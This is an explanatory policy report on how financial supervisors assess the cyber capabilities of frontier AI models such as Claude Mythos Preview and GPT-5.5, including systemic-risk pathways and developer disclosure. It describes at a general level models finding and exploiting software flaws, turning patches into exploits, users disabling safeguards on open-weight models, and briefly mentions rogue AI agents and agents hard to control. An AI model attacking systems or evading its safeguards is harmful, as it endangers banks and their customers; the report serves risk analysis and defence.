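# The knowledge gap between financial supervisors and frontier AI developers, and the risk to the financial system

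## Why financial supervisors say they cannot judge new AI models

Financial supervisors, such as the Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB), are public authorities that oversee banks, insurers and market infrastructure, including payment systems and clearing houses. Since April 2026, supervisors have treated the hacking ability of the newest AI models as a possible source of systemic risk, the risk that a disturbance impairs the whole financial system and not just individual firms. They have also said, some more openly than others, that they are still working out how large that risk is.

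The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The few companies that build them are called frontier developers, and Anthropic and OpenAI matter most here. A model's cyber capability is its ability to find and exploit software flaws, or to carry out an intrusion, when its safeguards do not stop it. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that prevent misuse of a capability. Security specialists call a software flaw a vulnerability, or a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of a flaw.

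### April 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers wrote that the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*. Anthropic gave access only to about 40 selected companies, under a programme named Project Glasswing.

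Within days, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting. The week after, finance ministers and central bankers arrived in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. Most had expected to discuss the Middle East conflict, private credit and government debt. Mythos dominated the talks instead, according to *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times.

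Some banks had access to the model before the officials who oversee them. The chief executive of Goldman Sachs told analysts that week, "We have the model", and JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley had it too. The US Treasury's technology team was still seeking access, according to American Banker, and most European regulators had not been able to test the model.

### What officials said they did not know

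"We must find out quickly" and "we cannot tell" are different admissions. Most of what named officials said in April was the milder one.

Andrew Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together the world's financial regulators. At Columbia University on 14 April, he said that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that central banks and regulators must quickly understand the model's implications. City AM's *Bank of England* quotes him asking "to what extent is this new version of the product going to be able" to find weaknesses that attackers could use, and paraphrases him as saying that many unknowns remained. His quoted words do not suggest that the question cannot be answered.

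Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, heads the FSB committee that monitors risks. He said in Washington that officials had "work to do" in judging how severe the Mythos risk was compared with dangers such as private credit and the energy crisis. He was willing to judge the present situation, though, saying "There is no immediate cyber attack, there is no immediate crisis", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal.

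ECB president Christine Lagarde said "I don't think there is a governance framework" for such models, a comment about rules rather than knowledge. François-Louis Michaud, the new head of the European Banking Authority, said of his agency's response that "we are now contemplating what is the right answer". He added that it had been hiring cyber specialists and was not starting from scratch.

In April, the Financial Times reported that some unnamed European regulators and executives said they had been left in the dark, because most of them could not test Mythos and so could not determine how much of a threat it posed. An executive at a large bank said it was "too early to know".

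By July officials had more evidence. OpenAI had released a model of similar strength, GPT-5.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had examined both. Named authorities now stated in writing what they still did not know, which was less than before. Bailey (2026) wrote on 9 July to Dame Meg Hillier, chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, that success in simulated environments "does not, alone, show that frontier models could yet carry out reliable attacks" on well-defended targets in the real world. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, similarly acknowledged in a footnote to *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that there are "limited data on the real-world application" of these models, though it called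 the available evidence "broadly consistent" in indicating that they can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, many of them serious.

UK authorities have still made judgements about some AI capabilities. In May the Bank of England, the UK Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, said jointly that the cyber capabilities of current models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", and at higher speed and lower cost. This is consistent with Bailey's caution in July, because a model can be better than a skilled person at finding flaws and still fail to get through a bank's defences unnoticed.

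Bailey's view is harder to reconcile with the ESRB's. The ESRB expects "a decisive short to medium-term advantage for attackers", whereas Bailey treats the balance between attackers and defenders as undecided. The ESRB's view has a sensible argument behind it, since banks have to test patches, wait for vendors and work with old systems, while attackers do not. But being able to move faster does not establish how large the attackers' advantage will be, and much of the ESRB's account of the models describes what they are "reported" to do. Bailey's position was easier to defend on the evidence available that July.

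### What a supervisor normally examines

Supervisors normally start with the individual firm. When the Treasury Committee questioned Bailey and three colleagues on 14 July, they spent a long time on capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. The Bank had lowered its benchmark for the system from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets, but a particular bank can face a higher requirement. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Bailey says that supervisors raise the requirement for banks that "cannot manage risk properly". Stress tests are another check on this. Throughout, supervisors can demand figures and question managers, and a bank that answers badly has to hold more capital.

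Supervisors treat technology in a comparable way, under the name of operational resilience. The UK authorities assume that disruptions will happen and ask each firm to show that it could maintain or restore its important services in a "severe but plausible" scenario. They also expect firms to manage risks from their suppliers. When so many firms rely on one technology supplier that its failure would hurt the whole system, the law may let financial authorities oversee that supplier directly, as a critical third-party provider. Britain's version of this regime was still coming into force in July 2026, with four companies about to become subject to it.

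A frontier model fits badly into that routine. Its developer is not a bank or an insurer, so the supervisor cannot set its capital requirements or inspect its risk management. If a bank buys the model, the supervisor can ask the bank about the contract. But in April, officials were worried that an outsider would use the model to attack a bank that may never have bought it. Outsourcing rules do not cover the attacker's use of the model because they apply only to services the bank has contracted for.

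Direct oversight of suppliers may not close the gap either. Bobby Dean, an MP on the committee, asked how far the Bank could look inside the "black boxes" of the companies entering the critical third-party regime. Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, replied that supervision was only about to begin and that the four companies were very open to discussion. That openness is useful, but it is unclear how much a supervisor would learn about a model from it.

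The EU's AI Act applies to developers that provide general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and the ESRB sees possible ways to use it. But the power to designate a model for extra obligations under the Act belongs to the European Commission, which does not supervise banks.

### Four questions

To judge whether a new model endangers the financial system, supervisors need to know what it can do, who can use it, how exposed financial firms are, and how fast those answers go out of date. In a letter covering much of the same ground, Bailey wrote that the balance between attackers and defenders would depend on how the technology improves, how quickly malicious actors get hold of it, and how quickly and thoroughly firms fix their weaknesses. Because all three were uncertain, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks after the stability of the system as a whole,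 worked with three indicative scenarios.

The evidence on what Mythos can do is strongest for finding software flaws. Anthropic claimed that by 22 May it had used the model to identify 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, though these may not all be real flaws. An attack on a bank also requires a working exploit, a way in, and undetected movement through the network, and there is less evidence that Mythos can manage these. AISI found that it could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, but also reported that the simulated networks it uses for such tests lack active defenders. Bailey mentioned other evidence that the most advanced models still struggle to work "reliably, persistently and covertly" in more demanding conditions. Future models may be more capable than these results suggest. The ESRB notes that developers had trained the current ones to write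 good code, and a model trained specifically to find weaknesses could presumably do better.

**Who can use it.** A capability is less of a threat if only vetted companies can use it than if anyone can buy it. In July Bailey said restricted access and the cost of running the models at scale were among the things limiting the risk. He told MPs that an attacker could not simply take Mythos home and plug it in. But he expected this barrier to weaken, because safeguards are not always reliable and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have much weaker ones. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, cites AISI evidence that open-weight models may trail the frontier by only four to eight months. Restrictions can also shut out defenders. After EU institutions had gained some access, Anthropic withdrew it, citing US export controls, and the ESRB concluded that Europe could not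 count on early access to future models.

**How exposed a financial firm is** depends on what software it runs, how quickly it can patch that software, and whether it can rebuild a system after a break-in. It has little to do with the AI model. Some of the exposure lies outside the firm. Banks use much the same software and the same cloud providers, so one flaw in a common product can expose many banks at once. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The ESRB warns that the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain and the open-source components underneath, and that some institutions are exempt from keeping one.

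**The answers go out of date quickly.** Bailey told the Treasury Committee that "these models have a shelf life of only about two or three months" before something more powerful replaces them. The Bank publishes its Financial Stability Report twice a year, so if he is right, two or three generations of models arrive between reports. For example, his July letter named restricted access as a limiting factor, but by November the Bank was reporting growth in the capabilities of open-weight models, which developers cannot restrict access to.

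### Who is ignorant of what

Officials tend to speak of a single gap in their knowledge. It contains three kinds of ignorance, and they call for different remedies.

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party knows something relevant that another does not. A developer knows how its model performed in internal tests and how much elicitation went into them. Elicitation is the effort spent on getting a model's best performance, for example with tools, prompts, a computing budget and safeguards switched off. The developer also knows who has access to the model and what misuse it has caught, and it has some idea of what the next model will be like. An authority learns these things when the developer shares them or when someone else tests the model. In April there was also an asymmetry between authorities, because officials outside the United States had little access to Mythos. Macklem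 said the FSB would share what information there was. The unnamed European regulators were complaining about information asymmetry, and access to the model would have addressed much of their complaint.

Access would have helped much less with what neither supervisors nor developers know. The clearest example is how a frontier model would fare against a well-defended bank, because the developer does not have a bank's live defences to practise on. Benjamin told MPs that banks with access were trying the models on their own systems by July. Such tests can find flaws but do not reproduce a hostile attack that defenders are trying to stop. The pace of progress is another example. Bailey said that people who run Anthropic and OpenAI had seen their models advance much faster than they expected, and that he had discussed Mythos with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. This testimony is second-hand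 and comes from companies that gain by seeming far ahead, though Bailey added that AISI's tests showed the same sharp advance. If this account is true, no disclosure rule could have given supervisors a forecast in March, because the developers did not have one to disclose.

The remaining kind of gap is in what developers know about the financial system. Banks and their supervisors know, for example, which payment service still depends on decades-old code and how long a bank needs to test a patch before installing it. Supervisors gather such information firm by firm and mostly have to keep it confidential. Bailey told Hillier that for that reason he could describe firms' preparedness only in aggregate. A developer can therefore measure a model's capability without being able to say what it would do to a bank, and the supervisor who knows the bank has to rely largely on the developer's account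 of the capability. Supervisors' knowledge of banks is also incomplete, as the gaps in the DORA registers suggest.

All this is separate from how banks use AI, in lending or trading for instance, because a bank that used no AI would still be exposed to an attacker who did. Bailey asked MPs to keep the two subjects apart.

### Statements from October and November 2026

Officials raised the alarm despite this uncertainty. At the end of August Bailey, as FSB chair, told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, 2026). His deputy, Sarah Breeden, had said in June that central banks must keep "the next technology surprise" from becoming a test of financial stability (Breeden, *Agents of change*, 2026). In Bangkok on 15 October she called the technology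 a "systemic risk" and was blunter: "It's not enough now to assume that the cyber attackers won't get through" (Cyprus Mail, *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches*, 2026). Her remarks there were mostly about recovering after a break-in, which supervisors can make progress on without settling what the latest model can do.

Bailey repeatedly raised the subject of testing. In a lecture in Zurich on 9 November, he asked for "more extensive model testing" before and after release, and for better reporting of incidents, according to LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst*.

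American officials voiced similar worries. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November of attackers equipped with AI, and of rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) exploiting weaknesses in the financial system. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that 87% of the Fed's contacts named AI as a salient risk in a survey published a few days earlier. The respondents were also thinking of AI companies' debts and a fall in share prices, so the figure does not measure concern about hacking alone.

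The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of 26 November 2026 described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat than in July. It cited more sophisticated agents, open-weight models, and recent incidents showing how hard agents are to control. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reports the Bank as saying that open-weight models may cost less to run than proprietary ones and that users can more easily disable their safeguards. Presenting the report, Bailey said that "AI does not stop at the borders". He called for international cooperation in testing new models, especially with China, according to Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

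Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to put AI on the agenda. In remarks his office released for a parliamentary appearance on 30 November, he described frontier models as advancing "much faster than anyone expected", according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). Bailey had already backed the G20 plan in an interview with Politico. According to the Turkish newspaper Sabah's 27 November summary of the interview, *BoE'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), he also called for access to the most advanced models, which European regulators had lacked in April.

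## How a model's hacking skill could become a crisis across the financial system

A model that can break into software endangers the financial system only if several other things also happen. Someone has to find flaws faster than before, and attackers have to turn those flaws into exploits before banks install the patches. The same flaw then has to let them into several firms, or into a supplier those firms share. Finally, the damage has to reach payments or clearing and frighten people into moving their money. Officials have published measurements for the early steps, but for the later ones they rely on reasoning and a few past incidents, most of which did not involve AI.

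### Finding flaws, and the price of an attack

Staff of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, counted the critical vulnerabilities added to a public US database (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026, *A Mythos moment?*). A vulnerability is critical if it scores at least nine out of ten for severity. High scores go to flaws that are easy to exploit, need no special access and could do severe damage, such as giving an attacker remote control of a machine. The database gained about seven critical vulnerabilities a day in 2018–21, 10 a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026.

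Aldasoro and colleagues say only that Mythos and the doubling may be related. The last window is seven weeks long and begins six days before Anthropic announced the model. The count also rises as the software industry grows and more people look for flaws. After an earlier jump, around the time the first AI coding assistants appeared, the count stayed fairly level for four years, so it may level off again. People who publish a flaw have often told the software's maker first, so part of the increase is defenders' work.

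Firefox is a clearer example of defenders' work. Monthly security fixes to the browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and each fix removed a flaw for every user who installed the update. Nobody knows yet whether that pace will last, since it depends on how many more flaws later models can find.

Aldasoro and colleagues also estimate that a full chain of attack steps uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text by which developers charge for their models. At July 2026 prices, this costs about $5,000–10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much on Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 or GPT-5.5, and as little as $50–100 on cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek.

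These prices are per attempt, and the cheap models may fail far more often. Of the models whose test results the bulletin reproduces, only Mythos and GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, and not every time. Suppose a $50–100 model succeeded once in 50 tries. Each success would then cost $2,500–5,000, and the 49 failures would give the target's security staff 49 chances to notice. A criminal gang that hoped to steal millions could still afford any of these sums. Bailey cited running costs as a limit on the risk. They do limit mass campaigns, since a thousand attempts using Mythos would cost $5–10 million, but they hardly limit a single attack on a well-chosen bank.

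### From patch to exploit

Banks have long relied on the delay between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack. A researcher who finds a serious flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and often waits as long as 90 days before publishing it, so that the maker can write a patch. Even after publication, the attack may be only theoretical until someone writes a working exploit and adapts it to a particular target, which used to take skilled people a long time.

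The ESRB argues that frontier models are removing these delays. Its main example is the patch. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see where the fault was. Attackers have done this by hand for years. A model can do it quickly and then write an exploit to use against any organisation that has not yet installed the patch. According to the ESRB, current models can reportedly complete the whole sequence in much less than a day, and the time between the first attack and widespread automated attacks falls from weeks to hours.

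Suppose an attacker needs 12 hours to build an exploit from a patch, while a bank needs five days to test the patch and install it on a payment system. The bank is exposed for four and a half days even if it starts work the minute the patch comes out. The ESRB calls this an unpatchable window. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand also warned in November that banks, insurers and payment systems have less time to fix weaknesses, according to News Wire's *Reserve Bank warns AI is speeding up cyber-attacks on NZ banks* (2026).

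There is some real-world evidence that attackers are exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure, though it does not isolate the effect of frontier models. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an IMF note (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), plots the average time between a flaw's public disclosure and the first confirmed attack that uses it. This average has fallen markedly since 2018, so the decline began years before Mythos. The latest figures may exaggerate the decline if the chart sorts flaws by year of disclosure, because a flaw disclosed in 2026 cannot yet have taken two years to exploit.

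The same note cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to others on the network, 65% less than a year earlier. CrowdStrike sells protection against them, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but it also sees many break-ins.

However, a footnote in the note reports that the vast majority of the attacks CrowdStrike detected involved no malicious software, and that the intruders moved through authorised pathways and trusted systems. Someone who logs in with a stolen or guessed password looks much like an employee. These intruders may still have used an exploit to get in, so the finding does not show that software flaws are unimportant. But a bank that had weak passwords or had not installed a patch from last year was easy to break into before Mythos, and an attacker has little reason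 to spend $10,000 on finding a new flaw there. Faster discovery of flaws should matter most at the well-run banks where these simpler methods fail.

### How a backlog builds up

A bank cannot install every patch at once. Its staff rank vulnerabilities by severity, by how likely attackers are to use them, and by what would happen if they did. They deal with the worst immediately and leave the rest for later, which works as long as the worst are few. Staff must assess each critical flaw separately, including what its patch might break, so the ESRB expects a flood of critical flaws to overload the process.

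The BIS counts can show how quickly that might happen. Suppose that 40% of critical flaws affect software that a particular bank uses. At 10 new flaws a day, four concern the bank, and at 20 a day, eight do. Suppose also that its staff can fix five a day:

| | 2022–25 | After 1 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws published per day | 10 | 20 |
| Of these, in the bank's software (40%) | 4 | 8 |
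| Flaws the bank can fix per day | 5 | 5 |
| Daily growth of the backlog | none | 3 |
| Backlog after 30 days | none | 90 |

The bank's staff work as hard as before, but they used to have a little spare capacity and now have a growing queue. If they take flaws in order of arrival, one that arrives on day 30 waits 18 days while they fix the 90 ahead of it. Even if arrivals then fell back to four a day, the backlog would shrink by only one flaw a day and take another 90 days to clear.

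Only the publication rates in this example come from data, and the result depends heavily on the other assumptions. If a quarter of critical flaws affected the bank instead of 40%, five would arrive each day and no backlog would form. One patch often fixes several flaws, and cloud companies patch much of their own equipment, so the bank may have fewer jobs to do than the count suggests. But the count leaves out every flaw that scores below nine. The ESRB points out that attackers can chain together several less severe flaws, which are the ones a busy bank puts off. Banks also cannot fix what their suppliers have not patched. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports calls for the authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

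Banks can clear a backlog of patches faster by testing each one less, but a faulty patch can itself cause an outage. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update to its security software, which crashed Windows computers around the world. The ESRB says the outage is regarded as the largest operational incident in history, and cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. CrowdStrike was not rushing to fix a newly discovered flaw, so the parallel with emergency patching is only partial, but hurried patching makes it more likely that a faulty update will reach many firms before anyone catches it. A bank with 90 critical flaws outstanding therefore has to weigh the risk of leaving a flaw open for longer against the risk of installing a poorly tested patch, and the better choice may differ from one system to the next.

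### Attackers and defenders

So far the same models have helped both attackers and defenders, but most of the measurable results are on the defenders' side. The extra Firefox bugs, for example, were found and fixed. Anyone with access to a capable model can run it on their own code before attackers do, and any flaws they fix before release won't need a patch.

An attacker needs only one way into a bank, while the bank has to protect every system all the time. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that a model that reduces the effort of searching for flaws can therefore help attackers more than defenders, even if both adopt it at the same speed. Hacking also suits these models because each step produces a log entry or error message that shows at once whether it worked. Defenders can use that feedback when they search for flaws, but the side effects of a fix may take days to appear.

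Even with access to a model, banks face financial and practical obstacles to defending themselves. Portfolio's *Az EKB szerint az AI felgyorsítja a kibertámadásokat* (2026), a Hungarian summary of the ECB's work on the subject, lists several. The most advanced models can be expensive and can slow down IT work, and a bank that uses an outside service has to consider what sensitive security information it is handing over. These obstacles are greater for smaller banks because tools and specialists have fixed costs. Firms may also search for flaws in widely used software less than would be good for the system, because the firm that finds a flaw pays for the search while every other user benefits.

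Any such advantage may be temporary. The ESRB thinks the models' defensive uses will probably outweigh their offensive ones in the longer run, as happened with earlier technologies. That could happen because software that has been in service for 20 years contains a limited number of flaws. Once defenders have found them, attackers have to look in newer code, which its makers have already checked with the same tools. But if each new generation of models finds more flaws that the last one missed, banks will never catch up. Another year or two of Firefox figures would help to show which is happening.

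Attack statistics are less helpful. Aldasoro and colleagues report that data breaches jumped in 2025 and that automated breaches became more common, but attackers do not say which tools they used. Share prices are no easier to interpret. Shares in several cyber security firms fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos, perhaps because investors thought the firms' products had become obsolete, or because they expected companies to defend themselves better with AI.

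### Several firms at once

A successful attack on one bank usually affects only that bank. In 2024 the IMF wrote that "cyber incidents thus far have not been systemic", according to the World Economic Forum's *Global financial stability at risk due to cyber threats, IMF warns* (2024). The ESRB likewise says that most past incidents affected single institutions and left the wider system working.

European data since then look similar. The European Banking Authority received nearly 5,500 reports of major technology incidents from financial firms between January 2025 and the end of September 2026, more than 4,000 of them from banks, according to Dagens PS's *Riksbanken varnar för AI-hot mot bankerna* (2026). These include ordinary faults as well as attacks, and the financial system has evidently absorbed them. The ECB says in CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks*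 (2026) that malicious acts caused a fairly small share of the major incidents at euro area banks over the same period, and that most of those had little impact. About a fifth of incidents began at outside suppliers.

This is good evidence about ordinary years, but weaker evidence about a rare event in which one flaw hits many banks together. Shared technology makes such an event more likely. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given month. If their weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that three or more suffer a breach in the same month is about one in 9,000. If all ten run the same vulnerable program, and an attacker who breaks into one breaks into all, the chance is one in 100. The average number of breaches is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who looked only at past averages could not tell the two systems apart. Real banks lie between these cases, since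 they use much of the same software but set it up differently.

An attacker can also deliberately cause the worse case. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary theoretical paper by two Federal Reserve economists, compares an accident with a deliberate attack on a group of AI agents that all run on the same model. An accident happens at a random time, whereas an attacker looks for the shared component, because the gain grows with the number of users while the cost of the attack stays about the same. The paper's numbers are illustrative and not fitted to real data, but the reasoning applies equally well to a common operating system or cloud provider.

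Concentration also has advantages. The ECB notes that large suppliers often have access to the most capable models and the expertise to use them, so a small bank may be safer on a big company's cloud than on its own machines. But the bank then risks failing at the same time as the company's other customers.

If attacks become more frequent, they could also overlap even when they exploit different flaws. Christodoulos Patsalides, the governor of the Central Bank of Cyprus, cited figures showing that around 800 publicly disclosed attacks in 2025 had a political dimension or targeted critical infrastructure, twice as many as in 2022 (Cyprus Mail, *CBC governor warns that cyberattacks threaten global financial stability*, 2026). These figures cover far more than finance and predate Mythos, but the increase matters because the ESRB thinks stability depends on attacks rarely succeeding and rarely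 coinciding.

### Payments and clearing

Some parts of the financial system are harder to replace than others. If one bank's website fails, customers of other banks can still pay their bills, but there is no easy substitute for the system that moves money between banks. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets and collect money from both sides to cover possible losses, are also hard to replace.

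Payment systems have failed before. Adrian and colleagues cite technical faults at CHAPS, Britain's system for large payments, in 2023 and at TARGET, its euro area counterpart, in February 2025. Both showed that an operational problem can reach core markets. These faults are evidence of what happens once a payment system stops, but not of how easily an attacker equipped with AI could stop one, or how long the operator would need to recover while the attacker was still inside.

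A closer precedent is an attack on a technology company that served banks. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) cites a study by Kotidis and Schreft, who found that attacks on such suppliers can disrupt payments and leave banks short of liquidity, the cash they need to make payments when they are due. Banks count on money coming in during the day to cover what they send out, so a bank that cannot send payments leaves others short, and they may then delay their own payments.

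Attackers may also find these systems harder to break into than the software Mythos is known for hacking. In May, the IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) identified two things that were still limiting the risk. Few people had access to the most capable models, and closed software written for the financial industry is harder to attack than open-source code, which anyone can read. The IMF expected both protections to erode quickly through wider training, the spread of capabilities and leaks. Closed software is a limited protection anyway, because a clearing house may still run it on a common operating system.

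### Confidence and withdrawals

An operational failure could become a financial crisis if it triggers withdrawals. The IMF says extreme losses from a cyber incident could make it hard for banks to fund themselves and raise doubts about their solvency. If several institutions then sell assets quickly to raise cash, known as a fire sale, prices fall and everyone else who holds those assets also loses money.

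Banco de España cites research by Gogolin, Lim and Vallascas that links cyberattacks to deposit outflows at small US banks. But money that leaves one bank normally moves to another, so it stays in the system. Banco de España therefore thinks a systemic episode would require simultaneous, severe and prolonged attacks on several banks, or on suppliers that many of them use. It found "no evidence of an immediate systemic threat" from models such as Mythos, but it wrote this in the spring, when it had only Anthropic's own account of the model, and it did not rule out a later threat. I know of nothing published since that shows an AI-assisted attack causing a bank run.

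Repeated attacks could also weaken banks slowly, without causing a run. Banks would have to spend more on security, and nervous investors might charge them more for funding. Companies that were attacked might fail to repay their loans. Each of these would lower bank profits, leaving the banking system with fewer resources to absorb losses from an unrelated shock.

### The ESRB's three scenarios

The ESRB describes three ways this could unfold in the EU. It says they are not predictions and assigns them no likelihoods, so they are best read as illustrations of what would have to happen for each outcome to occur.

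In the mildest scenario, criminal groups obtain capable models and attack smaller banks, crypto companies and other lightly defended firms. Some crypto companies go bankrupt, and the authorities have to wind up or restructure one bank. Customers of small banks move their deposits to large ones, and rating agencies downgrade the smaller banks, which drives out more money. The attacks themselves stay local. This scenario is the closest to what is already known, since it requires only more frequent attacks of a familiar kind and the deposit movements that researchers have observed.

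In the next scenario, foreign intelligence services gain hidden footholds in most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months, and use them to steal information for years. Banks notice oddities but attribute them to system noise. Nothing stops working, and the harm is lost secrets, lost trust and an unfair advantage for competitors abroad. This depends on a model staying hidden in well-defended networks for a long time, and in July Bailey found little evidence that models can do this.

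Only the last scenario ends in a breakdown of the whole system. A hostile state uses a frontier model to get inside payment, clearing and settlement systems and attacks them together, while a disinformation campaign spreads panic. The state also leaks the model so that criminals can join in. For this to work, intelligence agencies have to misjudge the target, the EU has to lack comparable models of its own, and the backup arrangements have to fail. The attackers, who act earlier than planned because they fear discovery, also have to succeed against several of Europe's best-protected systems at once. A state might manage that, but the published tests of frontier models do not show that it could.

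## How authorities can get information out of AI developers

Almost all the published evidence about Mythos depends on Anthropic's cooperation. The company ran some of the tests itself and gave outsiders access to the model for the rest. In April financial supervisors had little power to order it to run tests or provide access. They could read what it published, question it in private, try to get access to the model, rely on a public evaluator that had access, or wait for incident reports. Since August the law has given European authorities more power to get information, but this doesn't extend to those that supervise banks.

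### System cards and briefings

A developer usually publishes a system card with a new model. The card describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. A supervisor can compare it with the card for the previous model. But the card cannot cover misuse that happens after release, and it rarely discusses customers or the next model.

Developers withhold some information for good reason. *When machines attack*, a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), cites Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. It also cites Anthropic's statement that over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, which limited what the company could publish. Publishing the details would have helped attackers, but without them readers have to trust Anthropic's count.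 Cloudflare, one of Anthropic's partners, reportedly found about 2,000 bugs with the model, about 400 of them serious. That is better evidence because Cloudflare knows its own code, but these figures also reached the public through Anthropic.

An authority could check a claim like this without making the flaws public. It could pick 100 of the 10,000 flaws at random and ask the software makers, in confidence, whether each was real and serious. If they confirmed 90, the true share would probably lie between 84% and 96%, or 8,400 to 9,600 flaws. The check would take a few weeks of the software makers' time, and Anthropic would have to hand over the full list.

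A private briefing can cover more than a model card, including unpatched flaws, misuse the developer has caught and the timing of its next model. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos AI model triggers global cyber risk review*, media reports in the spring said that Anthropic was expected to brief the FSB on Mythos. There appears to be no public account of what the company told it. The FSB was a sensible audience because its members include authorities whose banks could not use the model.

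In a briefing, the developer chooses what to present, so officials hear conclusions and may never see the test records behind them. Officials can reduce this problem by sending the same written questions to Anthropic and OpenAI and asking for the records that support each answer. They can also keep the answers and compare them with what happens after the next release. If a developer said in March that its next model would be a modest improvement and then released Mythos in April, officials would have reason to trust its later predictions less.

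### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

A developer can gain by making its model sound dangerous, because a model that can break into anything is also an impressive product, and banks that fear it may want to buy it for their own defence. Anthropic has plenty to gain from banks' interest. It raised $107.3 billion in its stock market listing in November, and it has said that the 10 largest banks in the Fortune 500 are its customers, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work*.

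Critics have accused the company of stirring up fear to get attention. Crisanto and colleagues cite a count showing that in 2026 the company used "risk" 336 times, "vulnerability" 128 times and "safeguard" 121 times, compared with 30, 10 and 33 times for OpenAI. The comparison proves little, because a company that publishes longer safety documents will use these words more often whether or not it exaggerates.

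Developers also have reasons to play down a danger. A developer that admits a serious risk may have to delay a release, add safeguards that annoy customers, or stop selling the model. In June the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models because it was worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic described that risk as minimal, according to *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* (Crosman, 2026). Anthropic may have been right, but it would have had a strong reason to say this even if it were wrong, because agreeing with the government would have supported the case for restricting its own products.

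An unverified statement should change a supervisor's mind only a little. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 20 out of every 100 new models could seriously threaten banks.

- One developer likes attention. It issues a warning about 18 of the 20 dangerous models, and also about 56 of the 80 harmless ones. After hearing its warning, a supervisor should put the chance of danger at 18 in 74, or 24%, barely above the 20% it started with.
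- Another developer fears delay. It gives reassurance about 64 of the 80 harmless models, and also about 12 of the 20 dangerous ones. After its reassurance, the chance of danger is 12 in 76, or 16%.
- An independent test flags 18 of the 20 dangerous models but only eight of the harmless ones. A model that the test flags has an 18 in 26 chance of being dangerous, or 69%.

The developer's statement is weak evidence in the first two cases because the developer would often say the same thing whether or not the model was dangerous. A statement that goes against its interests is stronger evidence. If the developer that fears delay issues a warning anyway, the chance that the model is dangerous rises to 33% (eight dangerous models out of 24).

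A developer's actions can also show that it takes a risk seriously, especially when they could cost it money. In June Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer data from its most powerful models for 30 days to detect attacks. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company admitted the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business. A company that saw the risk only as good publicity would have had less reason to adopt the policy. Keeping Mythos off general sale also cost Anthropic revenue, although the restriction was good advertising.

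### Who could use Mythos, and when

Supervisors who distrust a developer's account can try to get access to the model themselves, or ask banks that have it. In 2026, whether they could do either depended heavily on where they were.

**April and May.** The launch partners in Project Glasswing included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase. Crisanto and colleagues count more than 50 further organisations that built or maintained critical software, while American Banker puts the figure at about 40 companies. Anthropic designed the programme to help defenders find and fix flaws, not to inform financial supervisors, and most of the early participants were American.

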